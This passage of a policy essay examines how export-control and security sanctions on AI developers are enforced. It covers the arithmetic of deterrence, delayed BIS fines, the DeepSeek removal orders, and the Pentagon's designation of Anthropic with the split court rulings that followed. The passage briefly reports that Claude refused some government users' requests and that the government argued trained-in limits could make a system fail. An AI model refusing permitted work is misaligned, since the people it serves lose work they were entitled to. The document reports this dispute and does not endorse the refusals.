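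Governments also hesitate to punish companies they depend on. Mitch and colleagues report that when FedRAMP was slow to authorise cloud services, some federal agencies used uncertified ones. Such agencies are unlikely to give up a service because its certificate has lapsed. Allies can also object. G42's exemption from chip licensing expires in April 2027, but refusing to renew it would offend a government that has promised enormous investments in the United States.

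Sometimes the enforcer lacks staff. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing the American health privacy law fell by 30%, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.

The best way to raise q is often to make the sanction smaller. Suppose BIS would revoke Tarn's access after only one in five detected breaches, but would freeze its access to new chips after nine in ten. If revocation costs Tarn $200 million, a freeze costs it $60 million, and p is 0.3, then the expected cost of a breach is $12 million under the threat of revocation and $16.2 million under the threat of a freeze. The smaller sanction therefore deters more, and BIS can keep revocation for a company that ignores the freeze.

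### Export fines that arrive years later

BIS has imposed some large fines for breaking the export rules on chips and related technology, but usually long after the breach:

| Company | What it sent to China without the required licence | Last breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Hard drives for Huawei | 2021 | $300 million in 2023 |
| GlobalFoundries | Chip wafers for a company tied to the chip maker SMIC | 2022 | $500,000 in 2024 |
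| Cadence | Chip design tools for a military university | 2021 | More than $140 million in 2025, including criminal penalties |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making equipment for SMIC | 2022 | About $252 million in 2026 |

The delays range from about two to four years, long enough for an AI developer to train several generations of models. GlobalFoundries paid much less than the others partly because it reported its own mistake, which is a sensible way to reward honesty.

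BIS estimated that Seagate's fine was more than twice its profit from the sales. But a fine of exactly twice the profit deters a company only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to be caught and fined. BIS also let Seagate pay it over five years.

All four companies do a lot of business in the United States, so BIS could collect the penalties. None of the cases involved poor security at a data centre, and in all four BIS punished the seller. The cases are therefore better evidence of the penalties Nvidia risks than of those Tarn risks.

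### Exclusion for poor security

There appears to be no public case of an AI developer losing chips or rented computing power because it guarded its model badly. The closest recent example affected a developer's sales. In 2026 three parts of the US government ordered products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed from systems under their authority. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security cited known technical vulnerabilities and DeepSeek's duty to give the Chinese government certain access. Better security could not remove that duty.

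Tarn therefore has no precedent from which to estimate q. How BIS treats the first few developers that fail an audit will set everyone else's expectations, so it should be especially careful to follow its published steps with them.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-known exclusion of an AI developer followed a dispute over how the military could use its model, and had little to do with protecting model weights. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon later insisted on "all lawful uses".

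The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March, Hegseth issued formal designations under two different laws.

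The government argued that Anthropic could train its own limits into Claude, so a military system might fail when soldiers needed it. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, although Anthropic later resolved the problem. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

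Anthropic answered that it had stated its limits openly in a contract and could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon also tested each version before installing it. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in its favor on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains.

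| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No, because nothing suggested it would commit sabotage | Yes, because training limits into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Would a milder measure have worked? | The Pentagon said no but never showed that it had considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break over a slow review of each system |
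| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive. But the judges reached opposite conclusions about retaliation and the right to a hearing, based on the same events.

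The Pentagon has a fair point that it should not rely on a model whose limits it dislikes, but as Lin noted, it could have bought a different one. Lin's view of the process is more convincing. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating with Anthropic after the announcement, telling the company "we are very close here". It is hard to see why such an emergency left no time to send Anthropic the reasons and read its reply. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract, and he finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

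Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled national security threats, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, according to the National Law Review.

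Anthropic's victory in California did not end its exclusion from Pentagon work, because the second designation is still in force (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that it raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

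Other developers may care more that good security did not prevent the ban on Anthropic. The company had passed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had FedRAMP High authorisation. If Tarn sees a 10% chance of losing its chips for political reasons whatever it does, it has less to lose from being punished for poor security. The $200 million loss shrinks to $180 million, and even with q at 90% the expected punishment falls to $48.6 million, so Tarn would save money by cheating.

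### Safeguards for recipients

American courts have begun to set minimum standards for exclusion, partly in cases brought by Chinese companies. Congress created the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies" partly to warn others away from them. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared being listed to a scarlet letter. In August the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond before making the decision final.

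This protection is uneven. The same court rejected a due process claim from the drone maker DJI that month (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). Lin also noted in the order that some foreign organisations have no due process rights under the US Constitution. Tarn, which has no staff or property in the United States, could easily be one of them. BIS should therefore write Tarn's rights into its regulations and the security annex to Tarn's contract.

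Tarn should know in advance which breaches lead to which sanctions, and BIS should give its reasons for each sanction it imposes. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence did not explain their DeepSeek orders. Homeland Security did, but published its notice 87 days after the date on the order, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). Its order against the software company Acronis gave federal agencies 60 days from 31 July to request exceptions. The public notice appeared on 30 October, a month after that period ended, according to The Legal 500's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion And Removal To Civilian Agencies* (2026). A contractor who first learned of the order from the notice was too late to ask an agency to request an exception.

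Notice before punishment could give a dishonest company time to destroy evidence, or a thief time to finish copying the weights. The administrator can deal with the first danger by preserving the logs before it contacts Tarn, and with the second by using its emergency power to suspend. In less urgent cases, 14 days is enough for Tarn to reply in writing.

The people who hear appeals should be independent of both the auditor and anyone negotiating with Tarn's government. They should be able to ask why a milder measure would not have worked. The law that Lin applied requires the Pentagon to explain this to Congress, but Hegseth's notices contained only a standard sentence saying no milder measure was available.

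Tarn also needs a way to regain access. Companies can, in principle, get off the Pentagon's list. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed ten organisations and added 65 in June 2026. But the D.C. Circuit (2026) recounts that the Pentagon listed DJI in 2022 without notice, refused its petition for removal and then listed it again, also without notice. A security scheme can be more predictable, because a repeat audit can show whether a company has fixed the problem.

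If the auditor finds Tarn's weights on a laptop, the administrator should send Tarn the evidence the next day and give it 14 days to reply. Tarn would have to delete the copy, search for others and prevent staff from making more. Meanwhile, BIS would freeze any new chips meant for Tarn. If a second copy turned up within a year, the data centre would stop Tarn's training runs. Tarn could appeal to an outside panel, which would have 30 days to decide. The data centre would restore access within a week of Tarn passing a new audit.
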